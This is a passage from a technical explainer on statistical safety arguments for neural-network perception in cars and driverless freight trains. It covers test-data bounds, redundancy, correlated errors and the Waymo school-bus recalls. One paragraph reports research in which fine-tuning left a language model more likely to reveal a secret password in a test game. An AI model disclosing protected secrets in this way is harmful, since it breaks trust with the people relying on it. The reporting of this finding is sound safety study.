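The figure of 0.11 is far too pessimistic, because most of the network's errors on images have no consequences. Developers can lower it with better information about what happens on the road, but they need separate evidence for each reduction.

The largest reduction comes from counting encounters instead of images. An encounter is one occasion on which the car must react to a pedestrian in its path. Suppose the million images come from 10,000 encounters, with 100 images each, and the network detected the pedestrian in time in every encounter. The 3/n rule then gives a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. If a car has one encounter every 100 hours, the bound on dangerous misses is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

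The encounter rate must come from records of real driving in the places where the manufacturer will sell the car. The hazard rate is proportional to the encounter rate, so a city-centre taxi with an encounter every hour would have a hazard rate 100 times as high with the same network. The 10,000 encounters must also be independent, so they can't come from the same few test drivers meeting the same people outside the same office every morning.

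Developers can count encounters only if they define what "in time" means. Cars usually act on more than one image, and a tracker, which is software that follows an object from image to image, can bridge a short gap in the detections. With Si and colleagues' stopping distance of 29 metres from 50 km/h, a car that should first detect a pedestrian at 50 metres has 21 metres to spare, which it covers in about 1.5 seconds. At 10 images a second, the network can miss the pedestrian in about 15 successive images before it is too late to stop. If the tracker needs three detections before it reports an object, the network can miss only about 12.

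To estimate the probability of such a run, developers have to count how often long runs of misses occur in recorded encounters. They cannot calculate it by multiplying the error probability per image by itself 15 times, because whatever hides the pedestrian in one image, such as a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, is usually still there in the next. They also have to verify the tracker, but it is ordinary software and the methods in Part 6 suit it well.

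The bound falls further if something else can prevent the hazard. For example, if a radar sensor triggers the brakes in nine out of ten encounters that the network misses, the bound falls to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The developers must measure this share among the encounters that the network missed, because the radar's average performance over all encounters could be much better. Some encounters, such as a child half hidden by a parked car, are hard for both sensors.

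| What counts as a dangerous event | Bound per hour | Multiple of the 10⁻⁸ target |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong image | 0.11 | 11 million |
| Every encounter in which the network detects the pedestrian too late | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| Only those late detections that the radar does not make up for | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 |

With these invented figures, the developers would still need 300,000 encounters without a late detection, 30 times as many as they have. Collecting that many encounters is at least conceivable, unlike collecting 11 trillion images.

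Reducing the figure further by the chance that the pedestrian jumps aside or suffers only a bruise would count those chances twice, because the manufacturer already took severity, exposure and controllability into account when it determined the ASIL. The target limits violations of the safety goal, not injuries. The car avoids a violation if the radar brakes it, but not if the pedestrian jumps aside.

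None of this helps much with false alarms. They can arise in any of the 36,000 images per hour, including images of an empty road, so a low encounter rate does not reduce them. Developers have to count how many false alarms per hour of driving last long enough to trigger hard braking.

### The formula for safety sensors

The formula that Morikawa and Matsubara borrow from IEC TS 62998-1, the specification for safety sensors, makes the same conversion:

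P > 1 − L/D

The number of calls per hour (D) times the probability of an unsafe output (1 − P) must stay below the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour (L). If D counts images, this is the errors-per-image calculation. If D instead counts encounters, and there is one every 100 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour permits an unsafe output with probability 10⁻⁶ per encounter. An engineer cannot tell from the formula which D is right for a camera that runs all the time but whose output matters only occasionally.

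The specification also sorts sensors into six performance classes. Morikawa and Matsubara reproduce the limits, given here as the permitted probability of an unsafe output:

| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted probability | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

A test on a million images with no errors would just about support class C. SIL 3 corresponds to class E, which would require about 120 million images with no errors.

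Their example avoids such numbers by assuming that a network's estimates of the distance to an object follow a normal distribution. Developers choose a range of error that the rest of the system can tolerate, and for class E this range must extend about 5.6 standard deviations to either side. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the car must stay safe when the estimate is wrong by up to 5.6 metres. Only one estimate in 40 million should fall outside the range, so, as with Braband and Schäbe's threshold, developers could hardly tell from data whether the normal distribution holds that far out. Morikawa and Matsubara say that the balance between the tolerated range and the required performance needs closer study. They add that the specification is not yet widely used, so each industry should discuss whether it suits learned components.

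### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Peleska and colleagues used the procedure to derive a hazard rate for a complete system. Their work is part of a German research project led by Airbus, which was interested in automatic taxiing, take-off and landing. The specifications and data for aircraft were not yet sufficient, so the team at the University of Bremen studied freight trains instead. These trains run on ordinary railway lines at up to 120 km/h with no driver or other staff on board.

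They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the figure for SIL 3, because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They exclude trains carrying dangerous goods, which would keep a driver. Two earlier studies support this rate. The railway standards do not yet set a figure for driverless trains, so they chose the target expecting that future editions will not be stricter.

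Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, so the module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it or the voter fails. Peleska and colleagues require all the conventional software and hardware to meet SIL 4 and therefore treat its design faults as negligible. The remaining sources of failure are random hardware failures and the two channels' errors.

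They describe the module as a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between states with given probabilities, and use a program to calculate the probability of a missed obstacle. The program treats the error probabilities of the two channels as variables, so engineers can insert better values later. Sensor and voter faults had little effect on the result, which is close to the product of the two error probabilities.

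For the worked example, Peleska and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. They note that published error probabilities were not below 2% for either kind of image processing. They also assume that a train meets an obstacle, or has degraded camera images, twice a day. One module then has a hazard rate of

(2/24) × 0.04 × 0.04 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

which is more than a thousand times the tolerable rate. (The earlier paper by Gleirscher and colleagues gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the same inputs, apparently a slip.) They therefore combine three modules, each with differently trained networks and different conventional software, and stop the train unless all three agree that the track is clear:

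(2/24) × (0.0016)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

| Design | Probability of missing an obstacle | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Peleska and colleagues conclude that cameras alone could make such trains safe enough. They would later like to let two out of three modules decide, to avoid needless stops. In that design, the train is in danger whenever two modules miss the obstacle. On the same assumptions, each channel could miss at most about 2.5% of obstacles for the system to stay within the limit.

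The calculation assumes that the system has one chance to detect each obstacle, although the cameras in the paper's model deliver 10 images a second. This is exact only if a channel misses an obstacle either in every image or in none. It overestimates the hazard rate if the channel has many independent chances to detect the obstacle as the train approaches, but underestimates it if only the first few images leave enough distance to brake. A freight train at 120 km/h needs a long distance to stop, so its system has to detect obstacles while they are still small in the image.

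The result depends much more heavily on independence. Six channels that each miss one obstacle in 25 can reach a joint miss rate of four in a billion only if their misses are independent. At two obstacles a day, the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 1.2 missed obstacles in a million. If just one obstacle in 100,000 is of a kind that all six channels miss, the hazard rate is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the extra modules do not reduce it.

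Peleska and colleagues take two precautions. First, the train stops if a camera's images show no shapes or only noise, and they expect at least one camera to detect fog or driving snow in this way. Second, to show that the channels process images differently, they use a tool that marks the pixels on which each channel's output depended. They then apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical dependence, to the two sets of marked pixels. If the test shows dependence, the developers retrain or redesign the network.

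It is doubtful that this test measures whether the channels' misses are independent. Two good channels should both mark the pixels that show the obstacle, so their explanations would be dependent even if their rare misses were not. Finding no dependence also would not rule out a shared miss on one obstacle in 100,000, because the sample will probably contain no such obstacle. By the 3/n rule, the developers would need about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss to show directly that the system meets its target. They need far fewer to confirm that each channel misses about 4%, so the hard part is showing that the misses are independent.

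Peleska and colleagues point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults. They propose certifying the detection system under ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, because both allow for errors that remain after training.

### Sorting images into classes

The 4% is assumed, and a manufacturer would have to measure it. Peleska and colleagues consider plain random testing impractical for small error probabilities. They also want evidence that the tests have exercised the whole network. They therefore divide the possible images into classes and test whether the sample covers every class.

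Henriksson and colleagues had found it unclear what equivalence classes could mean for a network. They are easy to define for the conventional channel, where all images that take the same path through the code belong to one class. For the network, Gleirscher and colleagues put two obstacle images in the same class if one can change gradually into the other with the network classifying every image along the way as an obstacle. Some pairs of obstacle images fall into different classes because every gradual change from one to the other passes through images that the network classifies as a clear track.

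The later report finds the classes with simpler mathematics that works directly on the network's layers. It also separates them by what the images show and whether the network is right. For a given type of obstacle, one class can contain images that the network recognises correctly, another images in which it misses the obstacle, and a third images in which it mistakes the obstacle for another type. Images of a clear track that raise a false alarm form further classes. This sorting uses the true content of each image, so the method needs labels as much as any other test does.

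The statistical test is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of cereal a person must buy to get every card in a series. If there are ℓ classes and an image falls into class i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of images needed to cover every class is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x))(1 − e^(−p₂x)) … (1 − e^(−p_ℓ x))] dx

For three classes with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, testers need about 101 images on average to see every class at least once, nearly all of them because the rarest class seldom appears. An average is not enough for a safety argument, so the testers repeat the sampling many times and record how many images each run needed. They then use these counts to choose a sample size that covers every class with a probability close to 1.

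Peleska and colleagues then suppose that they have overlooked a class, with probability p_u, and that the network misses every obstacle in it. They scale the other probabilities down by the factor 1 − p_u and calculate how many images they would need to cover this class too. If they test that many and nothing new appears, they reject this hypothesis with the chosen confidence. They add the largest p_u they have not ruled out to the estimated miss rate of the known classes, which also has an upper confidence limit. The sum is meant to be conservative.

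If the testers have overlooked a class that makes up one image in 1,000, the expected number of images in the example rises from 101 to about 1,009. To be 95% confident of seeing that class at least once, they need about 3,000 images. This is the 3/n rule again, since the chance that n images all avoid the class is (1 − p_u)ⁿ however the other images are divided into classes. The classes can show the testers which parts of the network they have exercised, but they don't reduce the number of images needed to rule out something unknown.

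The test also needs a large collection of images of obstacles on tracks, from which the testers can draw independent samples. Peleska and colleagues note that no such public collection existed in 2023. They tried their method for finding the classes with a fairly small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ therefore illustrates the calculation and what it would take to succeed, but it was not measured on any train.

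### Test images and real roads

The main objection to the procedure is that a bound from a test set applies to the road only if the test set matches the conditions there. In the earlier example, a bound from daytime images was about five times too low for a country with many rainy nights, and more daytime images would not have corrected it.

The 3/n rule allows for rare conditions that a random sample missed by chance, but not for conditions that the sample could never have included because of where, when or how the developers collected it. Lohn's 2020 paper on integrity levels made this point and called for tests outside the distribution of the training data. Performance declined gradually in his experiments, which gives some hope that results in light snow would indicate what to expect in heavy snow, but less hope of predicting performance on an entirely new kind of object.

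Peleska and colleagues argue that railways have an advantage here. The signalling system only lets a train onto approved track and keeps other trains away, so the train cannot leave the conditions it was designed for, whereas a car's owner can take it almost anywhere. But trains still meet people, vehicles and fallen objects, and Peleska and colleagues accept that there is no limit to the shapes these can have.

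Labels set another limit. Suppose that each of the million images shows one pedestrian, that the labellers overlook one pedestrian in 10,000, and that the network misses half of those. The test then hides 50 misses. The true miss rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 17 times the reported bound, even if the network found everyone else. Enlarging the test set would make this worse, because the reported bound would fall while the hidden misses grew in proportion. Developers who want to claim a very small error rate must first show that their labels are at least as good. They can, for example, have labellers watch the video backwards, since a few dark pixels at 50 metres often become an unmistakable person at 10 metres. (Labellers can also mark people who are not there, which makes the network look worse than it is.)

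Even a perfect test set becomes outdated as new kinds of scooter appear, fashions change and windscreens get scratched. The error rate then changes, even with the same weights. Engineers can check a capacitor's temperature with a cheap sensor, but no single instrument measures how much a street has come to differ from those in the test set.

Peleska and colleagues treat this as a separate task from approval. During operation, the system has to check whether the network is still reliable. Their network scores each type of obstacle and "no obstacle", so nearly equal scores indicate uncertainty. This check would catch some unfamiliar images, but not those that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Manufacturers therefore also need to collect and label new images after release, and repeat the calculation when the mix of images changes.

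### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

A test without errors still contains information that the 3/n rule ignores, because some correct answers are closer to being wrong than others. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to use this information for language models. They give each test input a risk score that rises as the model comes closer to failing, then extrapolate from the highest scores. Suppose one input in 10 scores above 1, one in 100 above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3. If this trend continues, one in a million will score above 6. If the system fails at 5, the developers can expect failures in a large deployment even though they saw none in testing.

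In symbols, S(τ) is the share of inputs with a score above τ, and the method assumes that for high scores

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

with a and b fitted to the highest scores in the test, usually the top ten. For pedestrian detection, the score could measure how close the network came to dropping each person it found.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies three sources of error in such forecasts. The highest few scores in any sample vary by chance, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. The true relationship may be a curve instead of a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Deployment may also contain a rare and risky kind of input that the test lacked, which makes the forecast too low. The abstract of an earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes the tendency to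 overestimate risk as favourable for safety, but explains that kinds of failure missing from the test can cancel it.

The third error appeared with real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from a collection of chatbot conversations and estimated the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven language models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and compared it with 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

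These experiments used language models and a simple simulated grid in which an agent avoids traps, so the size of the errors can't be applied to cameras. But the errors arose because the test sample missed rare, dangerous cases, which can happen with cameras too. In the grid, about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually had none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. The forecast then described only the harmless layouts, much as Braband and Schäbe's bell curve would describe only ordinary obstacles if the sample lacked a person lying between the rails.

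Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures of overall difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. A close match between the statistics of test images and road images is therefore weaker evidence that the test is representative than developers sometimes assume. If one road image in a million shows something new, such images hardly affect any average, but they can account for most of the dangerous errors in a fleet.

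To fix this, they change the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, and train the model so that its results on the test part predict its worst results on the deployment part. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in the grid. The worst failures also became less severe. But when they trained without a safeguard in the password game, the forecast improved partly because the model got worse, with its highest probability of revealing the password rising from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

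The training works only if the large set already contains the rare inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect it to be most useful when developers need many forecasts from small test sets, such as for each new set of tasks after release. A car manufacturer with enough recorded encounters could use it to check a new region with fewer images. The manufacturer would have no scores to train on for kinds of encounter its cars have never recorded.

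## Redundant networks and errors they share

Showing that one network misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million takes about three million independent encounters without a miss. Hardware engineers rarely test a single part that extensively. Instead, they install two or three parts of moderate quality and multiply their failure probabilities. Redundancy is the most promising tool in the fourth premise for networks, but it works only if the parts fail independently.

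### Multiplying failure probabilities

Suppose that a car has two brake computers, either of which can stop it, and that each fails in a given hour with probability 10⁻⁵. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

By the 3/n rule, engineers need about 300,000 failure-free hours to support the figure for one computer, but they would need 30 billion to support the joint figure directly.

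A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause, such as water in a housing that holds two redundant computers. If each computer fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If 1% of each computer's failures also disable the other, that probability is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Reliability engineers call this share of failures β, and for redundant parts it often matters more than the failure rate of either part.

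Hardware engineers can expect a small β because two parts wear out separately. The abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* gives this reason and warns that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software. For two copies of one frozen network that receive the same image, β is 100%. Developers who want redundancy must therefore vary the images, the networks or the sensors.

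### Voting over three frames

The cheapest option is to run one network on several frames. Si and colleagues, who proposed the measure called functional reliability, illustrate this with a detector named FSSD that scores 90.2%. They count a pedestrian as present if the detector finds the person in at least two of three frames. If the frames are independent, this happens with probability

3 × 0.902² × 0.098 + 0.902³ ≈ 0.973

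The share of missed pedestrians falls from 9.8% to 2.7%.

However, the 90.2% is an average precision, not a probability of detection. A detector reports an object when its confidence score exceeds a threshold, and lowering the threshold finds more pedestrians but also produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises the share of correct reports across the range of thresholds. The same detector might find 80% of pedestrians at one threshold and 95% at another, so putting its average precision into the voting formula would not give a miss rate for the car.

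Even if 90.2% were the right number, the frames would not be independent. Si and colleagues quote a speed of 65.8 frames per second for smaller images. At that speed, the first and third frames are about 0.03 seconds apart, and a walking pedestrian moves less than 5 centimetres in between. Suppose that half of the misses are common to all three frames. The detector then misses 4.9% of pedestrians in every frame. Each frame independently misses about 5.15% of the others, and the vote fails with probability

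0.049 + 0.951 × (3 × 0.0515² × 0.9485 + 0.0515³) ≈ 0.056

So the car misses 5.6% of pedestrians instead of 2.7%. Most of the missed pedestrians are the 4.9% that the detector would miss in any frame, and more frames of the same kind would not help. If nine tenths of the misses were common to all frames, the vote would still miss 8.9%, hardly better than a single frame. Voting mainly helps against flicker, when camera noise hides a pedestrian for one frame.

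### Three wrong networks as a "safe fault"

Developers could instead run several different networks. Morikawa and Matsubara propose treating a joint error by three or more of them as a hardware "safe fault", which needs no further measures, but only under strict conditions. Each network must run on a sufficiently independent element, detect its own faults and stop its output before it can disturb the others. The networks must also differ in function or in design. Networks with different functions use different kinds of input. For a difference in design, they want separate teams to train different types of model on different data, which is known as N-version design, where N is the number of versions.

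The hardware rule sets no maximum failure rate for the parts, and it doesn't need one because electronic parts seldom fail. Three independent parts with 100 FIT each would all fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻²¹. Three networks that each miss 4% of obstacles, as assumed in the freight train study, would all miss about one obstacle in 16,000 even if their errors were independent. The exemption therefore depends on low failure rates as well as independence, and a perception network may lack both.

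### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Long before neural networks were common, software engineers tested whether separate teams make independent errors. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

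Knight and Leveson then ran all the students' programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

The published failure counts make it possible to work out what independence would have predicted:

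| | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more of the 27 programs failed | about 126 | 1,255 |
| Inputs on which both programs of an average pair failed | 0.36 | 13 |

A single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average. Adding a second program, so that the system failed only if both did, would have reduced failures by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 1,900.

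Some of the shared faults show how this happens. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than 0.01. Students from both universities contributed to the shared faults, so a common teacher does not explain them.

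The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a calculation based on independence can overstate reliability, not that redundancy is useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They also pointed out that hardware has the same problem when parts share a design. In one accident, a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant aircraft system. Hardware designers respond by searching for common causes and changing the design, and Knight and Leveson thought software might need equivalent techniques.

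### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. They imagine a large population of versions that different teams might write for the same task. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these versions that fail on it. If a developer draws two versions at random, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, this gives

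P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The independence calculation gives the first term. The second term is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

Redundant networks can fail independently on any given image and still fail together more often than their overall failure rates would predict. Suppose a population of pedestrian-detection networks makes errors only on images from rainy nights, which make up 1% of all images, and each network misses the pedestrian in 10% of those. Each network then has an overall failure probability of 0.001. If two networks failed independently over all images, both would miss the pedestrian in one image in a million. But both networks face the same rainy nights, where they both miss the pedestrian with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Over all images, that is one joint miss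 in 10,000, a hundred times more than predicted.

Eckhardt and Lee give an example distribution of θ in which about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and the hardest inputs cause at most one version in ten to fail. The average failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Majority voting among five versions reduces this by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders of magnitude under the independence model. Getting below 10⁻⁹ would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. The distribution is invented, but its spread is mild compared with the gap between daylight and rainy nights in the earlier sections.

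Voting can even make errors more likely. If 60% of all networks would miss a certain pedestrian, the majority of three randomly chosen networks misses that pedestrian with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single network, because a network that detects the pedestrian is often outvoted. Adding more networks raises the probability further.

The model assumes that all versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Using different methods makes joint failure less likely, and in theory can make it even less likely than for independent versions, if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. So a developer gains more from a second network that tends to fail on different inputs than from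 a second team that uses the same method.

### How often different networks err together

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured this effect for object detectors in a driving simulator. They compared two ways of adding versions. In one, the same detector processed images from up to five cameras, spaced 30 centimetres apart at the front of the car. In the other, up to five different detectors processed the same image. For each set-up, they calculated the share of objects on which every version was wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections:

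| Versions | One detector, several cameras | One camera, several detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

The five different detectors are thus all wrong on less than a quarter as many objects as the first detector alone. If all five had the first detector's error rate of 19.4% and erred independently, they would all be wrong on only about 0.03% of objects, or one 160th of the observed share. Nearly all of the reduction comes from adding the second and third detectors, as one would expect once the remaining objects are those every detector finds hard.

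The choice of detectors matters as much as their number. Nagao and Machida tested every pair from a pool of seven. Two members of the YOLO family, which have similar designs, were both wrong on 15.6% of objects. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, have different designs and were both wrong on 7.1%. The paper's other figures imply that, if the detectors' errors were independent, both detectors in either pair would have been wrong on about 4% of objects at most. Different designs clearly helped, but even the best pair shared nearly twice as many errors as independent detectors would.

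These shares are also a best case, because they count an object as handled if any version gets it right, and a car cannot determine which version that is. When Nagao and Machida combined the five detectors using three voting rules, the average precision was between 0.41 and 0.56. RetinaNet, one of the five, scored 0.588 alone. Four detectors with a majority rule scored slightly higher, at 0.609. The experiment used one simulated town and general-purpose detectors, so these numbers don't apply to a production car. The numbers for the extra cameras are probably too pessimistic, since an object appears at a slightly different place in an offset image and the comparison can treat a correct detection as an error.

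The insurer Munich Re has a commercial interest in such correlations because one shared error could lead to many claims at once. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, employees of Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, trained several kinds of image classifier on the same 2,000 pictures. The errors of two convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other kinds of model. The researchers did not try to make the models accurate, so the result is limited evidence about well-trained networks.

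Larger and more capable models may agree more in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. It found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in another, about double the baseline or more. Agreement was higher among models from the same company and among more accurate models. The result for accurate models fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory, because improvement removes errors on easy questions and leaves those on hard ones.

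In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives only 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

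Language models train on heavily overlapping text, while two car suppliers that use their own recordings may share less data. A pedestrian detector also doesn't choose from a list of possible wrong answers, so the figures for identical wrong answers don't apply to it. The driving simulation is a closer comparison, and its errors were also far from independent.

### Cameras, radar and lasers

Using different sensors is the most promising way to get the favourable case in Littlewood and Miller's theory. A camera needs light, but a radar works in darkness because it sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. A lidar does the same with laser pulses. Si and colleagues give the example of a car entering or leaving a tunnel, where the sudden change in brightness blinds the camera but not the lidar.

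Mobileye has built its case for self-driving cars on this idea. One subsystem perceives the surroundings using only cameras, and another uses only radar and lidar. Each produces a picture complete enough for driving, and engineers validate each subsystem separately as well as the combined result.

Redundancy is attractive mainly because it reduces the data needed. With one pedestrian encounter every 100 hours, the ASIL D target allows one miss in a million encounters. If each subsystem misses at most one in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the two together meet the target. Under the 3/n rule, each subsystem then needs 3,000 encounters without a miss, instead of three million for the combination.

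The saving disappears if the developers also have to prove independence. The joint probability is always

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar and lidar miss, given that the camera missed)

For the target, the last factor must be at most one in 1,000. To show this, the developers need about 3,000 encounters that the camera missed and the other subsystem did not. The camera misses one encounter in 1,000, so they have to record about three million encounters, as many as they would need to test the combination directly.

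Butler and Finelli reached a more general version of this conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They hold that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it as an axiom. The case for independence is stronger when subsystems rely on different physics than when they merely have different programmers, and this makes a low joint miss rate plausible. It does not show whether both subsystems fail in one encounter in 100,000, which would be ten times the acceptable rate.

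Several causes besides a blocked view could lead to errors even in a car with both camera and lidar. Heavy spray weakens both camera images and laser echoes. People often label lidar recordings with the help of camera images, so the labels for both networks can omit the same objects. If both subsystems pass their results to one planning program, a mistake in that program affects the car regardless of which sensor was right.

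Developers must also decide what the car does when the subsystems disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports a pedestrian, it brakes for the false alarms of both, but if it waits for both to agree, it misses every pedestrian that either one misses. Adding a third subsystem and taking a majority vote eases this conflict but adds expense. Keeping the sensors' data separate can also cause the car to miss people, because a faint echo and a dim shape in the same place may together indicate a person even when neither subsystem would report one by itself.

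A more modest claim requires much less data. To show that radar and lidar catch nine in ten of the pedestrians that the camera misses, developers need about 30 camera misses, all caught by the other sensors, or roughly 30,000 pedestrian encounters in all. That much data can justify claiming a tenfold reduction in misses, but not a thousandfold one.

### One fault in every car

Redundancy within each car does not make failures in different cars independent. In the earlier example, a fleet of a million cars had about four random hardware failures a year that violated a safety goal. Suppose instead that a software release has a 1% chance of containing a fault that causes 400 dangerous events a year across the fleet. The expected number of events is also four a year, but the hardware failures occur in a few cars every year, while the software causes either no events or 400 a year.

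American recall forms reflect this difference, since manufacturers must estimate what share of the recalled vehicles has the defect. For a bad batch of parts, the answer may be a few per cent. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because of a risk of collisions with roadway barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the estimated share is 100%. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator for road vehicles.)

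A second Waymo recall that year shows how hard it can be to find and remove a shared fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event by monitoring its cars in the field. The recall covered software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release.

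NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. By early December, officials in Texas had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that all of them had the corrected software by 17 November. Waymo said a software issue contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. This suggests that the cars usually noticed the bus but misjudged when they could continue. Waymo's explanation does not establish whether the fault was in trained weights or in rules that people wrote. Either way, the whole fleet shared the fault, because every car carried the same weights and rules.

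The correction did not end the violations. Austin's school district reported five in November, after Waymo's updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

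At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA. Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus during that stop. The remote assistant was a redundant channel very different from the software, and it failed on the same bus. The board's case page lists the cause of this and the similar Austin incidents as still under investigation.

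Waymo and its regulator, NHTSA, also argued about the case in different terms. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited a crash rate, saying its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January he added that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, as CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports. NHTSA treated the violations, however rare, as a defect whose cause Waymo had to remove, and it is now investigating what caused the incidents that followed the repair.

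## How much test and field data each approach needs

The amount of driving needed to support a claim about a rate, such as Waymo's about injury crashes, depends on how low the claimed rate is, how much confidence developers want, and how many failures they see.

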